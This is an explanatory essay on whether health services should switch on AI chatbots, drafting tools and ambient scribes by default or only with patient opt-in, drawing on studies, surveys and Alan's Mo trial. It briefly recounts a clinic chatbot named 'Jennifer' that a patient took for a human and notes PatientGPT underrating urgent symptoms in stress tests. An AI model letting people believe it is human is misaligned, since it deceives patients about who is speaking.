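# Opt-in or default activation of AI in patient communication, and what counts as meaningful consent

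## Where AI enters patient communication, and what a patient can agree to

Hospitals and clinics now use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to answer patients' questions, help patients write to their doctors, draft the doctors' replies and turn recorded consultations into notes. Under an *opt-in* arrangement, a health service uses the AI for a patient only after that patient agrees. Under *default activation*, the service uses it unless the patient objects, and may or may not tell the patient that it is using AI. Much of the dispute over which to use is about what consent can mean when the AI is a small part of an ordinary visit or message.

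### Four uses

A *patient-facing assistant* converses directly with the patient. In 2026, Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, launched one called PatientGPT in its patient portal, the website and app where patients see their results and write to their doctors. According to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026), it explains laboratory results in plain language, flags possible drug interactions and helps patients book appointments. The model receives both what the patient types and the patient's medical record. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026), a report for the health news site STAT, gives the example of someone who asks about gut pain while taking the weight-loss drug Mounjaro and gets an answer that refers to their own prescription.

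The patient reads the answer first, usually with no clinician involved. During the pilot, a clinician monitored every conversation. After the launch, Palmer reported, clinicians would check a random 20 or so a day, while a separate AI system reviewed all of them. An error can therefore reach the patient before a clinician can catch it. When testers deliberately tried to make PatientGPT go wrong, it failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, in some cases by underrating urgent symptoms. The figure is hard to interpret because Hartford's study did not specify the scenarios.

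Patients who open PatientGPT know from its name that it is AI, but other assistants are easier to mistake for a person. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) recounts the story of a patient who had been messaging a friendly clinic representative named Jennifer about refills and an appointment. When the patient arrived at the clinic and asked to say hello to Jennifer, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot.

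AI can also help patients write. At Vanderbilt Health, in Tennessee, a patient with a medical question can opt for an assistant that asks a few follow-up questions and then drafts a fuller message to the care team. The patient's words go to an OpenAI model along with the hospital's triage instructions, and the patient can edit or discard the draft before sending it. This all happens on the patient's screen, so it is hard to miss, but without a label patients could mistake the questions for an ordinary web form.

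An *AI-drafted reply* is a message that a model writes and a clinician sends after review. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, builds a drafting tool called Art into the clinician's inbox. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Art writes a plain-language explanation as the clinician looks at a laboratory or imaging result, and the clinician can edit it before the patient sees it. Epic reports that Memorial Hermann's staff have written more than 55,000 messages with Art. To draft replies to patients' messages, the tool uses earlier messages and information from the record, according to eMarketer's *Physicians are using genAI to respond to their patients’ MyChart messages*. The patient receives a message from the doctor that may look the same as one the doctor typed.

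Drafting also starts before anyone has decided to reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied how 75 health professionals at a large New York health system handled drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. The software generated a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, and the professionals used 19.4% of the drafts overall. Most of those patients had their messages processed by a model but received none of the text it generated.

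The *ambient scribe* records a consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. *Less typing, more talking* describes one such system at the Cleveland Clinic, where a phone app records the visit with the patient's consent and the software produces a structured report for the record and a summary for the patient. More than 4,000 of the clinic's physicians and advanced practice providers have begun using it. The scribe records the audio of the whole conversation, which may include things a patient would never put in a portal message. The clinician sees the draft first, and Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation FAQs* assure patients that the care team reviews and approves every note before it enters the record. This review is needed because, as KFF Health News warns, scribes sometimes invent details or leave out important ones. A patient who wasn't told about the scribe might notice a phone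 on the desk and a doctor typing less than usual, but might not realize that a scribe was in use.

### How widely health services use them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on particular tools, 28% used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024, and 19% used it to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9%. Doximity, an online network for physicians, found that 29% used ambient scribes in its survey of November 2025 to January 2026, up from 20% the previous spring.

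Counts of hospitals give higher figures, but they don't measure how many patients a scribe has recorded. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study by Emory University researchers, found that 62.6% of the 2,784 American hospitals using Epic had adopted a scribe by June 2025. It counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that made a scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes involved it.

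Patient-facing assistants started much smaller. Hartford piloted PatientGPT in about 400 conversations before opening it to tens of thousands of patients, and Sutter Health in California tried Emmie, Epic's own assistant, on fewer than 100 people. Novant Health and Atlantic Health have also adopted PatientGPT, according to eMarketer's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance*. Palmer reported that Amazon launched an assistant for its One Medical patients in January 2026, two months before Hartford's pilot. About 32% of American adults already turn to chatbots for health information or advice, according to a March 2026 poll that the American Hospital Association cites, though most of them use general products such as ChatGPT.

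Patients report far less AI use than physicians do. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) gives the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026: 16% said a health provider had used AI in their care, 37% thought none ever had, and 46% did not know. Ashoo, a physician, contrasts the 16% with the 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey who report AI in their practice. This contrast overstates the gap, because the 81% includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered, and the most common single use was summarising medical research, which patients would not expect to see. These caveats do less to explain the 46% who did not know. Some of them may have encountered AI without realising it, since drafted replies and scribes leave almost nothing for a patient to notice.

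### Three permissions

A patient asked to agree to AI may be giving any of three permissions. The first is to *interact* with a machine where the patient might have expected a person. The second is to *process* the patient's health data with a model. The third is for *secondary use* of those data beyond the patient's own care, for instance to train or improve a product.

These permissions apply differently to the four uses. An assistant like PatientGPT needs both the patient's interaction and their record, but a patient could reasonably want the conversation without sharing the record and accept more general answers. When a model drafts a reply, it processes the patient's message, but the patient corresponds only with a doctor and never interacts with the model. Any of the four can lead to secondary use, depending on what the health service has agreed with its supplier.

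When asked, patients distinguish between accepting an AI scribe and sharing their data with its vendor. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York who had experience of a scribe. Of these, 77 were comfortable with their physician using one, and 61 did not want their data shared with the company that supplies it. Since those figures add up to 35 more than the number of patients, at least 35 people held both views. A single yes would therefore misrepresent the views of at least a third of this group. The proportion may not carry over to other patients, because the sample was young and well educated and comfort in a survey is not the same as a decision in the consulting room.

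The question clinicians usually ask leaves the distinction out. A typical version, from KFF Health News, begins "Are you OK if I use an AI scribe" and then mentions help with notes. It covers the recording but not the vendor. What happens to the data afterwards varies a good deal between hospitals. MetroHealth tells patients that it stores their information on an encrypted server for 30 days and then deletes it. An internist in the study by Lawrence and colleagues was uncomfortable that, according to the product team, transcripts would be stored for up to a year while the team studied them to improve the technology. In a statement reproduced in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Hartford says it does not use patients' health data to train *external* AI models. That wording leaves open whether K Health, which developed PatientGPT and is partly owned by Hartford,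 may use the conversations to improve PatientGPT itself.

Under European data-protection law, the *controller* in such a contract is the body that decides why and how data are used, normally the hospital, and the *processor* is the supplier that handles the data on the controller's instructions. A scribe company that only produces notes for the hospital is a processor, but if it decides to use the recordings to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own justification.

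### Four arrangements

Health services can set up any of the four uses in four ways. Under *opt-in*, the AI runs only after the patient takes a *positive action*, a deliberate act such as pressing a button or saying yes. A *forced choice* presents the AI and the human alternative side by side, with neither preselected, and requires the patient to pick one before continuing. In both cases the AI waits for the patient, but a patient who ignores the question gets the ordinary human service under opt-in and cannot continue under a forced choice. *Default activation with notice* runs the AI, tells patients so, and leaves them free to object. *Default activation without notice* runs the AI without telling patients, so they cannot in practice use any right to object.

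| | Opt-in | Forced choice | Default with notice | Default without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing assistant | Patient opens a labelled assistant | Portal offers "AI assistant" or "member of staff" | Assistant answers first, under an AI label, with a route to a person | Assistant answers under a human name |
| Help with writing | Patient presses a button for help | Patient picks "write with AI" or "write alone" | AI questions appear, with a label and a way to skip them | Questions appear as if part of an ordinary form |
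| AI-drafted reply | Software drafts only for patients who have agreed | Patient picks AI-assisted or staff-only replies | Software drafts for everyone, and patients learn of it | Software drafts for everyone, and replies carry only the clinician's name |
| Ambient scribe | Clinician asks, then records | Check-in form offers "AI scribe" or "typed notes" | A sign or letter announces recording, and patients can object | Clinician records and does not mention it |

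Some of these cells describe common practices and others describe rare ones. NYU Langone's clinicians ask patients for verbal consent before turning on the scribe. Vanderbilt's writing assistant is opt-in for now, though the hospital plans to make it the default. Software that drafts replies would naturally run on every message, because a draft is useful only if it is ready when the clinician opens the inbox.

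Some health systems give patients clearer notice than others. UC San Diego Health adds the line "Part of this message was generated automatically" to the message itself and names the physician who reviewed and edited it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, members of the health system's AI governance committee had debated whether disclosure was necessary, since clinicians already use other shortcuts and the news might worry patients. The survey *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* gives that second concern some support. Participants preferred the AI-drafted messages but were slightly more satisfied when they weren't told that AI had written them. The researchers still recommended disclosure. UI Health in Illinois gives weaker notice through a general web page, *Automatically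 Generated Messages in MyChart*, which states that the hospital is exploring AI tools. The page invites questions and comments but mentions no way to refuse.

Even San Diego's line reaches patients only after the model has processed their message, and patients who get no reply get no notice. In the New York study, that would have been the case for four out of five messages. A notice that covers processing has to reach patients before they send the message.

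### What a yes has to contain

Lawrence and colleagues list four core elements of informed consent, which are standard in medical ethics. *Disclosure* means giving the patient the relevant information, and *comprehension* means the patient has understood it. *Voluntary choice* means the patient could have refused without pressure or penalty, and *authorisation* is the act of giving permission.

A click alone can show authorisation, because the log records that someone signed in to the patient's account pressed a button at a certain time. A copy of the screen as it appeared that day, if the health service kept one, is evidence of disclosure, but the click is not. The log is not evidence of comprehension either, because the entry is the same whether the person read every word or none. Whether the choice was voluntary depends on what the patient would have lost by refusing. A patient often loses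 little by refusing a scribe, because the clinician will probably go back to typing notes by hand. Refusing an assistant could have considerable consequences if the alternative is a long telephone queue, but the click looks identical in both cases. A spoken yes in the consulting room has some of the same weaknesses, though there the patient can at least ask a question and get an answer.

The click also authorises only what was stated on the screen. A patient who presses "start chat" has agreed to chat. Whether they have also agreed to let the model read ten years of medical records, or to let the supplier keep the conversation, depends on what they could see next to the button.

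## The case for asking patients to switch the AI on

Clicking to opt in is weak evidence that a patient understood what they agreed to. A health service that runs the AI by default has even weaker evidence, because it knows only that the patient did not object. Some patients stay silent because they are content, but others missed the notice, didn't know they could refuse or didn't want to make a fuss in front of the doctor. One patient in the New York study by Lawrence and colleagues asked whether opting out was possible, or whether this was how the office would work from now on. If that patient had said nothing, a hospital using default activation would have counted them as willing.

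Supporters of opt-in therefore want patients to switch the AI on before it does anything. Nobody expects patients to approve a hospital's billing software, so supporters need to explain why AI in patient communication is different. They have some good reasons, though these apply more strongly to some uses than to others.

### What a deliberate start protects

Patients who write to a doctor expect a doctor to answer, and that expectation affects what they disclose and how much they rely on the reply. In the New York study, trust in their clinician was a central reason patients accepted a scribe. They assumed that a doctor they trusted would not use a tool that handled their information carelessly. A hospital that uses a model to answer in the doctor's place without asking patients benefits from that trust, although they never extended it to the model.

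A patient who has to press a button with the assistant's name on it has at least had the chance to learn who is about to speak. A label at the top of the chat gives the same information, but patients can miss it, whereas they have to find the button to use the assistant. One physician in the study made a similar point about scribes, preferring to ask patients at the moment of pressing record because "otherwise it feels sneaky somehow". The argument is strongest for an assistant that talks to the patient and weak for AI-drafted replies, where the patient has no conversation with a machine to start.

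Drafted replies do raise concerns about data, since a model processes the patient's message even if the patient never interacts with it. Patients tell clinicians things, in messages and in person, that they tell few other people. In a survey by Lawrence and colleagues, several respondents feared that someone could use a recording against them, and many expected to hold back on subjects such as sexual health if a scribe was running. Patients who hold back may get worse care, so there is a clinical as well as a moral reason to ask them first.

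If opt-in fails, a patient who would have welcomed the AI still gets the clinician they came to see, whereas if default activation fails, a model has already processed the words of someone who would have refused, and a later objection can't undo that. How much this matters depends on the hospital's contract with the supplier. According to Vanderbilt Health, the company behind the model in its message assistant keeps none of the patients' information, so there is little left to undo. If a supplier trains a model on recordings, a patient who objects afterwards has no practical way to have their words removed. This comparison assumes that a clinician is available to patients who don't turn the AI on.

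### Who recommends it

Lawrence and colleagues recommend opt-in for ambient scribes. They say patients should hear about the scribe before the visit, through the portal or at the front desk, and again just before the recording starts, so they have time to decide and a chance to change their minds. The explanation should cover what the tool can and can't do, where the data go, and what the supplier, rather than the clinician or hospital, is responsible for. They want hospitals to keep this consent separate from the general treatment consent form. They also suggest a partial opt-in, under which a patient could accept the scribe for a routine check-up and refuse it for a mental health assessment.

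The recommendation goes somewhat further than their evidence. The patients and clinicians in the study disagreed about the best process, and many patients asked only for a clear way to opt out, which default activation with notice can also provide. Nearly all the patients wanted to know where the audio goes and who can hear it, which supports fuller disclosure under either arrangement. Lawrence and colleagues also draw on a 2025 commentary by Cohen, Ritzman and Cahill, who argue that a generic notice isn't enough and that some conversations, such as those about partner violence, may be unsuitable for recording.

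Anibal, Huth and colleagues (2024), researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, take a stronger position in *Simulated Misuse of Large Language Models and Clinical Credit Systems*. They argue that patients should decide which of their data go into which model and for which task. If a patient is uncomfortable, clinicians should not use AI in that patient's care, "even if thought helpful by the providers". Patients could also refuse to discuss their health with a chatbot and deal only with human staff.

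They worry about what institutions might do with the data later. They had the model GPT-4o act as a system that rations services and privileges according to people's health records and behaviour. In one scenario, a patient lets a transcription tool record their speech for clinical notes. A screening model later detects possible Parkinson's disease in the patient's voice, and the system raises their insurance premium. The researchers wrote the criteria that GPT-4o applied, so the exercise shows that a recording made for notes could be used this way, but not how likely that is.

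Anibal and colleagues call their proposal an opt-in structure, but a well-run default arrangement also gives patients the right to refuse. They make two stricter demands, that patients receive a clear spoken and written explanation of any AI involvement and that a human alternative exist. The human alternative is the more expensive of the two, because a hospital that brings in an assistant to relieve its staff must still keep enough staff for every patient who declines it.

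Four of the five researchers return to the subject in a 2026 paper on research data, *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* (Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues). They point out that people who contribute recordings or heart traces to a public dataset can't foresee what later models will infer from them, and that nobody can practically reverse the training of a model. In their view, rules on later use can't replace an honest explanation when researchers collect the data. They conclude that medical research institutions owe people an informed opt-in. The argument applies well to secondary use of patients' messages, which doesn't directly benefit the patient, but less well to an answer the patient needs the same day.

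### How Mo asks

The best-documented example of opt-in comes from Alan, a health insurer based in Paris that covered about 700,000 people in October 2024. Its members have been able to message doctors through its app since 2020. In the summer of 2024 it added Mo, an assistant built from several language models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conversational Medical AI* how a conversation ran that autumn.

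Members first saw a consent screen about the automated processing of their health data by language models, and Alan activated Mo only for those who agreed. A member then wrote to a general practitioner as usual. Mo read the message and checked whether it could handle the question. It did not take insurance or administrative questions, and it left the conversation to a human if there were signs of mental distress. Otherwise, it paraphrased the member's concern and offered a choice between starting with Mo and waiting for a physician. If the member didn't answer within 15 minutes, a physician took over.

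Mo had to read the member's message to restate it, so the model was processing the member's data before the member pressed the start button. Members therefore gave permission for that processing on the consent screen, and pressing the button gave permission only for the conversation. Mo and the physician appeared side by side, as in a forced choice, but the design is an opt-in because a member who ignored the question got the physician.

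A physician had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes. The physician could hide a message, but then had to take over the conversation, and the member could see that a message had been hidden. The physician could also stop Mo at any point, after which Mo never resumed, and could contact the member directly in an emergency. When Mo had finished, the physician read the whole exchange and wrote to the member to confirm that a doctor had overseen it, endorse or add to the advice, and answer any remaining questions. The app showed Mo's messages in a different colour from the physicians' so that members could tell them apart.

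Mo typically replied in 12 seconds and members in about a minute, and Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation. So although the reviews were quick, a member could finish talking to Mo before the deadline for reviewing its first message. The physician's closing message was an important safeguard because it guaranteed that the member would hear from a doctor even if the earlier reviews came too late to change the conversation.

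### What Alan's trial found

Alan ran a randomised trial of this design from 30 September to 20 October 2024. Members opened 1,566 conversations during Mo's operating hours, and Mo ruled out 640 of them, leaving 926. Alan offered Mo in 474 of these, chosen at random, and physicians alone handled the other 452. Among the members offered Mo, 81 declined, 53 did not answer in time, and 340 started with it, of whom 298 completed the conversation.

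Alan's headline opt-in rate is 81%, or 340 of the 421 who answered. Those 340 are 72% of everyone offered Mo. Lizée and colleagues specify that the 81% applies to respondents, but Alan's public summary, *Is AI ready for patients?*, omits that qualification and gives the figure as a share of conversations.

Members rated their conversations afterwards, with these average scores:

| | Offered Mo | Physicians only |
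|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Trust (out of 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Empathy (out of 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |

The differences in satisfaction and clarity were statistically significant but small. Only 17% of conversations in the group offered Mo received a rating, against 24% in the other group, or roughly 80 ratings against 110. If members whom Mo irritated tended to leave without rating it, the averages would be too favorable to Mo. Mo's speed may also explain some of the difference, since physicians typically took nearly five minutes to reply. Members who used Mo also heard from a physician at the end, so their scores reflect both.

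The physicians rated 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, they marked 45 as poor and hid three. They judged no conversation dangerous overall, but found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. Alan told the public that no conversation had raised safety concerns, which is more reassuring than the paper's findings. The reviewers were Alan's own doctors, and they knew they were rating Mo.

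### What the trial leaves open

The trial randomised whether members were offered Mo, and everyone who was offered it got the same question. The results therefore can't show whether asking worked better or worse than opening the chat with Mo and giving members a button to reach a doctor. To find out, Alan would have had to assign members at random to one design or the other. The higher satisfaction in this trial supports offering Mo, but it shouldn't be credited to the opt-in.

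The members offered Mo had also said yes once before, on the consent screen. Lizée and colleagues don't report how many refused there. If many did, the share of all Alan's members willing to use Mo would be well below 72%.

The members were also young. Their average age was 32, three quarters were 36 or younger, and none was over 67. They were customers of a company that markets itself on its app, and they were used to consulting doctors by text. Alan's summary nonetheless describes Mo as seemingly a universal solution and lists "seniors" among the groups equally represented. The trial gives little idea of how people in their seventies and eighties, who use hospitals most, would answer the same question.

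Alan's technology company paid for the study, and five of its six authors were employees with stock options, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat it. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and the paper reports them clearly enough for anyone to recalculate the 81%.

With those limits, the trial still supports the case for opt-in. Most people accepted the AI when asked, even though they had come to talk to a doctor and the screen told them plainly that they could wait for one. In interviews with members, Lizée and colleagues identified trust in Alan, openness about the AI and a repeatedly refined interface as likely reasons for the high acceptance. Refining the interface could raise acceptance by helping more people understand the choice or simply by getting more of them to press yes, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well people understood it.

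### What Mo's members agree to now

Mo has changed since the trial. Alan's *Researching AI products*, a November 2025 account of its user research, describes Mo as a central companion that guides members to the medical chat, health content and customer support, and reports that it brings in 30% of the traffic to Alan's video consultations. Members who open Mo as a separate assistant no longer expect a doctor to answer, so one of the main reasons for asking patients to switch the AI on is weaker than it was in 2024. The research also found that members worried about wrong answers and about what Alan did with their data. Some who had never felt comfortable asking an AI health questions later sent Mo photographs of their skin and laboratory results.

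The bigger change is that a physician no longer reviews every message, under Alan's *Mo Beta Program* (2026), the terms of service dated 13 March. A separate AI system checks each of Mo's answers and flags those that need a health professional. Alan also draws a random sample of about 0.5% for review, so a mistake that the checking system misses has about a one in 200 chance of being caught this way. Alan aims to review flagged answers within 15 minutes between 7 a.m. and midnight, and within three hours overnight.

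A professional who spots an error can phone the member, but can now also give the correction to Mo, which writes and sends a new message. In 2024 the member could tell from the colour of the message whether a doctor had written it. Now a doctor's judgement can reach the member in a message from Mo, so the member's choice to start the AI no longer makes it as clear who is speaking.

Mo now covers more subjects too. Under its terms, it offers personalised guidance on topics including mental health, but gives no diagnoses or treatment recommendations. It can also draw on a member's insurance claims history if they explicitly consent. Alan promises never to use the conversations for decisions about cover, premiums or claims. This promise matters more than it would at a hospital, because Alan both runs the assistant and insures the member.

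Alan's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in the version of 26 November, still requires consent before a member interacts with Mo and describes its use as voluntary. But members who consented in October 2024 agreed to an assistant whose every message a doctor would read, which is not what members agree to today. The trial's safety results also apply to the earlier arrangement, since they depended on physicians who could hide bad messages and who spoke to every member at the end.

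A strict view of opt-in would require Alan to ask members again after a change of this size. Under its terms, the company instead gives reasonable notice of material changes and treats members who keep using Mo after the changes take effect as having accepted them. Continued use is something a member does, but it is hardly a deliberate answer to a question, so a service that begins with an opt-in can later rely on something much closer to silence.

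The terms also let authorised staff read conversations, with names and other identifying details replaced, to improve the service. Alan doesn't use the conversations to retrain the underlying models and forbids its suppliers to do so. Improving the product is still secondary use, and members accept it as part of the terms for Mo as a whole, without the separate choice about each task that Anibal and colleagues want patients to have.

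### Vanderbilt's assistant

The message assistant at Vanderbilt Health asks patients for much less. It went live on 1 April 2026 at one primary care clinic, and the hospital is extending it in stages. Patients who opt to use it can stop its follow-up questions at any point or send their original wording unchanged. The assistant gives no medical advice and doesn't replace the patient's plain language with clinical terms.

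Members who chose Mo got an AI's answer before a doctor's. Vanderbilt's patients write to their care team either way, and the AI only affects how complete the message is. Patients lose little by refusing it, though they may wait longer for a reply. Patty Wright, the chief medical officer for Vanderbilt's adult clinics, says staff often have to go back to patients for missing details, which can add a day to the wait. The AI's follow-up questions appear to be good. In a 2024 study by the hospital's researchers, AI-generated questions were as clear and brief as clinicians' questions, and more useful.

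Vanderbilt plans to make the assistant the default way of sending a message once the rollout is complete, so its current use of opt-in looks more like a careful way to introduce a new tool than an endorsement of the ethical case for opt-in. Patients will still be free to send exactly what they wrote, but they may lose control over whether the model processes it. At present, they choose before the model reads anything. Under a default, the model would presumably have to read the first message before the patient could decline, because the assistant tailors its questions to the patient's concern.

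Vanderbilt is tracking how patients use the assistant and whether they get answers sooner. If it publishes figures from before and after the switch, they would be more directly relevant to the choice between opt-in and default than anything in Alan's trial. However, a comparison over time is weaker evidence than a randomised one.

### What asking costs

Clinicians in the New York study described several drawbacks of opt-in. One internist said that when you are counting every second of a visit, consent with an explanation is "a waste of time". Another had found that asking made some patients suspicious. A third doubted the value of forms sent before the appointment, because some people agree without reading them and others miss the form and so lose the benefits.

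The complaint about time mostly concerns who does the asking. If a patient has read about the scribe in the portal, the clinician needs only a sentence to confirm it in the room, which is roughly what Lawrence and colleagues propose. In a chat, the patient can answer in a few seconds, but a patient who doesn't answer may wait much longer for a reply. The 53 members who didn't answer Mo's offer could have waited up to 15 minutes before a physician took over, while members in the other group typically heard back in under five. Lizée and colleagues think most of the 53 expected a slow reply and weren't watching the chat. Alan could have avoided the delay by alerting a physician as soon as Mo asked.

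Suspicion is harder to answer, because some of it is justified. Patients in the New York survey were much less willing to accept a scribe after reading a fuller description that covered data storage and the companies involved. Someone who wants scribes widely used would count those patients as a loss, but supporters of opt-in would reply that they would otherwise have agreed to something they didn't know about, and that an informed refusal is a proper result of asking. On this view, the 81 members who declined Mo lost nothing they wanted. The only people who lose out from being asked are those who would have said yes but never answered, who are at most the 53.

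How much people lose by not responding depends on how good the AI is and what they get instead. Alan's members who didn't respond got a doctor, but they missed a faster reply and, going by the ratings, a slightly clearer conversation. The trial didn't measure anyone's health, so it can't show whether they were worse off medically. The loss could be larger in other settings. Patients who overlook a form are more likely to be those who struggle with forms, the portal or the language, and some of them might have gained the most from help with a message.

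Anibal and colleagues argue that people often exaggerate the risk of opt-in yielding smaller and less representative research datasets, and that standard statistical methods can correct for it. That may be right for datasets, where a statistician can give more weight to underrepresented patients, but no comparable correction can help a patient who never saw the opt-in question and went without help.

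Asking can also lead patients to agree when they would rather refuse. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one of the internists asked. A patient who mumbles agreement as the doctor is about to press record has taken a positive action, but the consent may mean very little. One patient suggested that the front desk ask instead, so that nobody feels pressured to agree. That would help, but a receptionist may not be able to say where the recording goes.

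The case for opt-in is weakest when patients cannot choose a clinician instead. During the trial Mo worked from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., when Alan's doctors were also answering the chat. Mo's current terms provide for reviews through the night. In 2024 the doctors' chat closed at midnight, and if it still does, a member who feels ill at three in the morning can either press the button for the AI or wait until seven. Pressing it then is poor evidence that the member was content to talk to an AI instead of a doctor.

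## The case for default activation with notice and a right to refuse

Doctors use many tools without asking the patient first, such as software that reads electrocardiograms, calculators that score risk, and online references that summarise research. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) presents a paper by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, who note that clinicians don't usually discuss such tools with patients, even though the tools affect treatment. Supporters of default activation see an AI scribe or a drafted reply as another such tool. They would use it without waiting for each patient to agree, but would tell patients about it and switch it off for anyone who objects. Patients would still be told more about the AI than they are about the software that reads their electrocardiograms.

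### Sutures, textbooks and night calls

*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. In one group, a bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon needs permission to use a particular suture, and whether the surgeon should give way if the patient wants a different one that the surgeon thinks is wrong. The same participant then asked whether a doctor on call who looks something up in the middle of the night should disclose it, or whether a doctor who fails to look it up poses the greater risk.

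The second example is better because it shows how a duty to ask or tell could discourage clinicians from doing something that makes care safer. The suture comparison depends on the patient's preference leading to a worse operation. But a patient who refuses a scribe asks only that the doctor write the notes some other way, as doctors did until recently, and this doesn't override anyone's clinical judgement.

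A physician in the same group couldn't think of a way for users to turn some models off, and wondered whether a patient who objected to AI on principle would then be unable to get care. Some participants suggested telling patients about the AI without letting them opt out. That avoids the practical problem, but it is a weaker arrangement than default activation with notice and a right to refuse. The problem hardly arises with a scribe, which the clinician has to start, but it does arise with drafted replies if the software runs on every incoming message.

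Hatherley (2025) gives the fullest philosophical defence of the comparison in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, arguing that clinicians do nothing wrong if they don't disclose AI that helps them reach a decision. Hatherley borrows from the law professor I. Glenn Cohen examples of other things that shape a doctor's judgement, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the last 30 patients they saw. Nobody expects a doctor to list these for patients. However, Cohen doesn't extend this reasoning to scribes, and he co-wrote the commentary that calls a generic notice inadequate.

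One reply is that patients see AI differently from a textbook. In surveys that Stanford Health Policy cites, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to know about it. Hatherley answers that preferences alone can't create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor wouldn't owe them that information. This is a fair point, but it shows only that some preferences are bad reasons for disclosure, and wanting to know who is recording a conversation about your health isn't a prejudice.

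Hatherley also worries that disclosure can protect hospitals more than patients. A hospital that has told patients about a poorly tested system may feel it has done its duty, and the blame for any harm shifts away from the people who chose the system. This worry is stronger for opt-in, because a patient who pressed a button appears to have accepted the risk. It gives health services a good reason to test the AI properly under any arrangement, but it does little to justify leaving patients uninformed.

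Hatherley's argument, if it works, goes past default activation with notice and supports telling patients nothing. Mello and colleagues don't go that far. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they think that disclosing every tool is impractical and can overwhelm patients and erode their trust, so they propose a framework for deciding what to disclose. The Houston discussions led to a similar idea, that the amount of disclosure should depend on how directly the AI affects a decision or reaches the patient. Ulizio and colleagues say that a doctor who consults a risk calculator need not mention it, but a doctor who uses AI to write portal messages or visit notes should. So even on a view that generally accepts the comparison with ordinary tools, patients should be told about scribes and drafted replies.

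In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man said he trusted his physician and wouldn't ask about AI, just as he wouldn't ask a plumber what tool he was using. Another patient wanted to know if AI was used, because the physician's opinion would then be partly the AI's. Both were talking about diagnosis, where a doctor still forms the opinion.

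### The cost of asking, and what a patient who doesn't answer loses

Clinicians in New York complained that asking took time and made some patients suspicious, and one Houston provider expected to spend most of a visit explaining AI. These objections apply to notice as well as to opt-in. NHS England's guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, suggests wording for clinicians to use before they start a scribe. It is about 120 words long and takes a little under a minute to read aloud. Adding "Is that all right?" would take another second or two, plus however long the patient needs to think. A patient inclined to be suspicious of a recording will probably be suspicious whether the doctor announces it or asks about it. Saving this time and avoiding this suspicion would require default activation without notice.

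Supporters have a better argument, which is that asking for consent can become a formality. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes the many forms that American patients sign before they see anyone, covering billing, benefits and much else. Patients rarely read or understand these forms, and if they don't sign, they can't get care at that clinic. If consent to an AI scribe becomes another of these forms, the hospital will get a signature without the patient learning anything. A doctor who tells patients plainly that a scribe is running, and stops it on request, may leave them better informed.

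Under opt-in, patients who never answer miss out, and how many do depends on how the health service asks. Hardly anyone ignores a doctor who asks in person, so few would miss out on an AI scribe unless they were asked on a form beforehand. Drafted replies are different because no clinician is with the patient when the message arrives. A hospital would have to ask everyone through the portal before its software drafted anything, and many patients would never see the question or get round to answering it.

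How much those patients would lose is uncertain. The benefit of drafted replies looks modest. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that drafts improved response times by 7% at NYU Langone. Scribes seem to help more. An evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters in England found that direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5% and appointments became 8.2% shorter. In *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (2026), Hassey and Gooch, two doctors who are critical of scribes, don't dispute these figures, but they cite the largest randomised trial of scribes, in which one product cut documentation time by less than a tenth and the other didn't cut it at all.

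The benefits may also go to other patients. If an AI scribe shortens appointments, the surgery can see more people, so under opt-in a patient who never answers the question makes the queue slightly longer for others. This gives a health service a reason to prefer default activation even when the individual patient has little to gain. It is also a reason to be careful about who presents the choice, because the service benefits when patients accept and also explains what refusing would mean.

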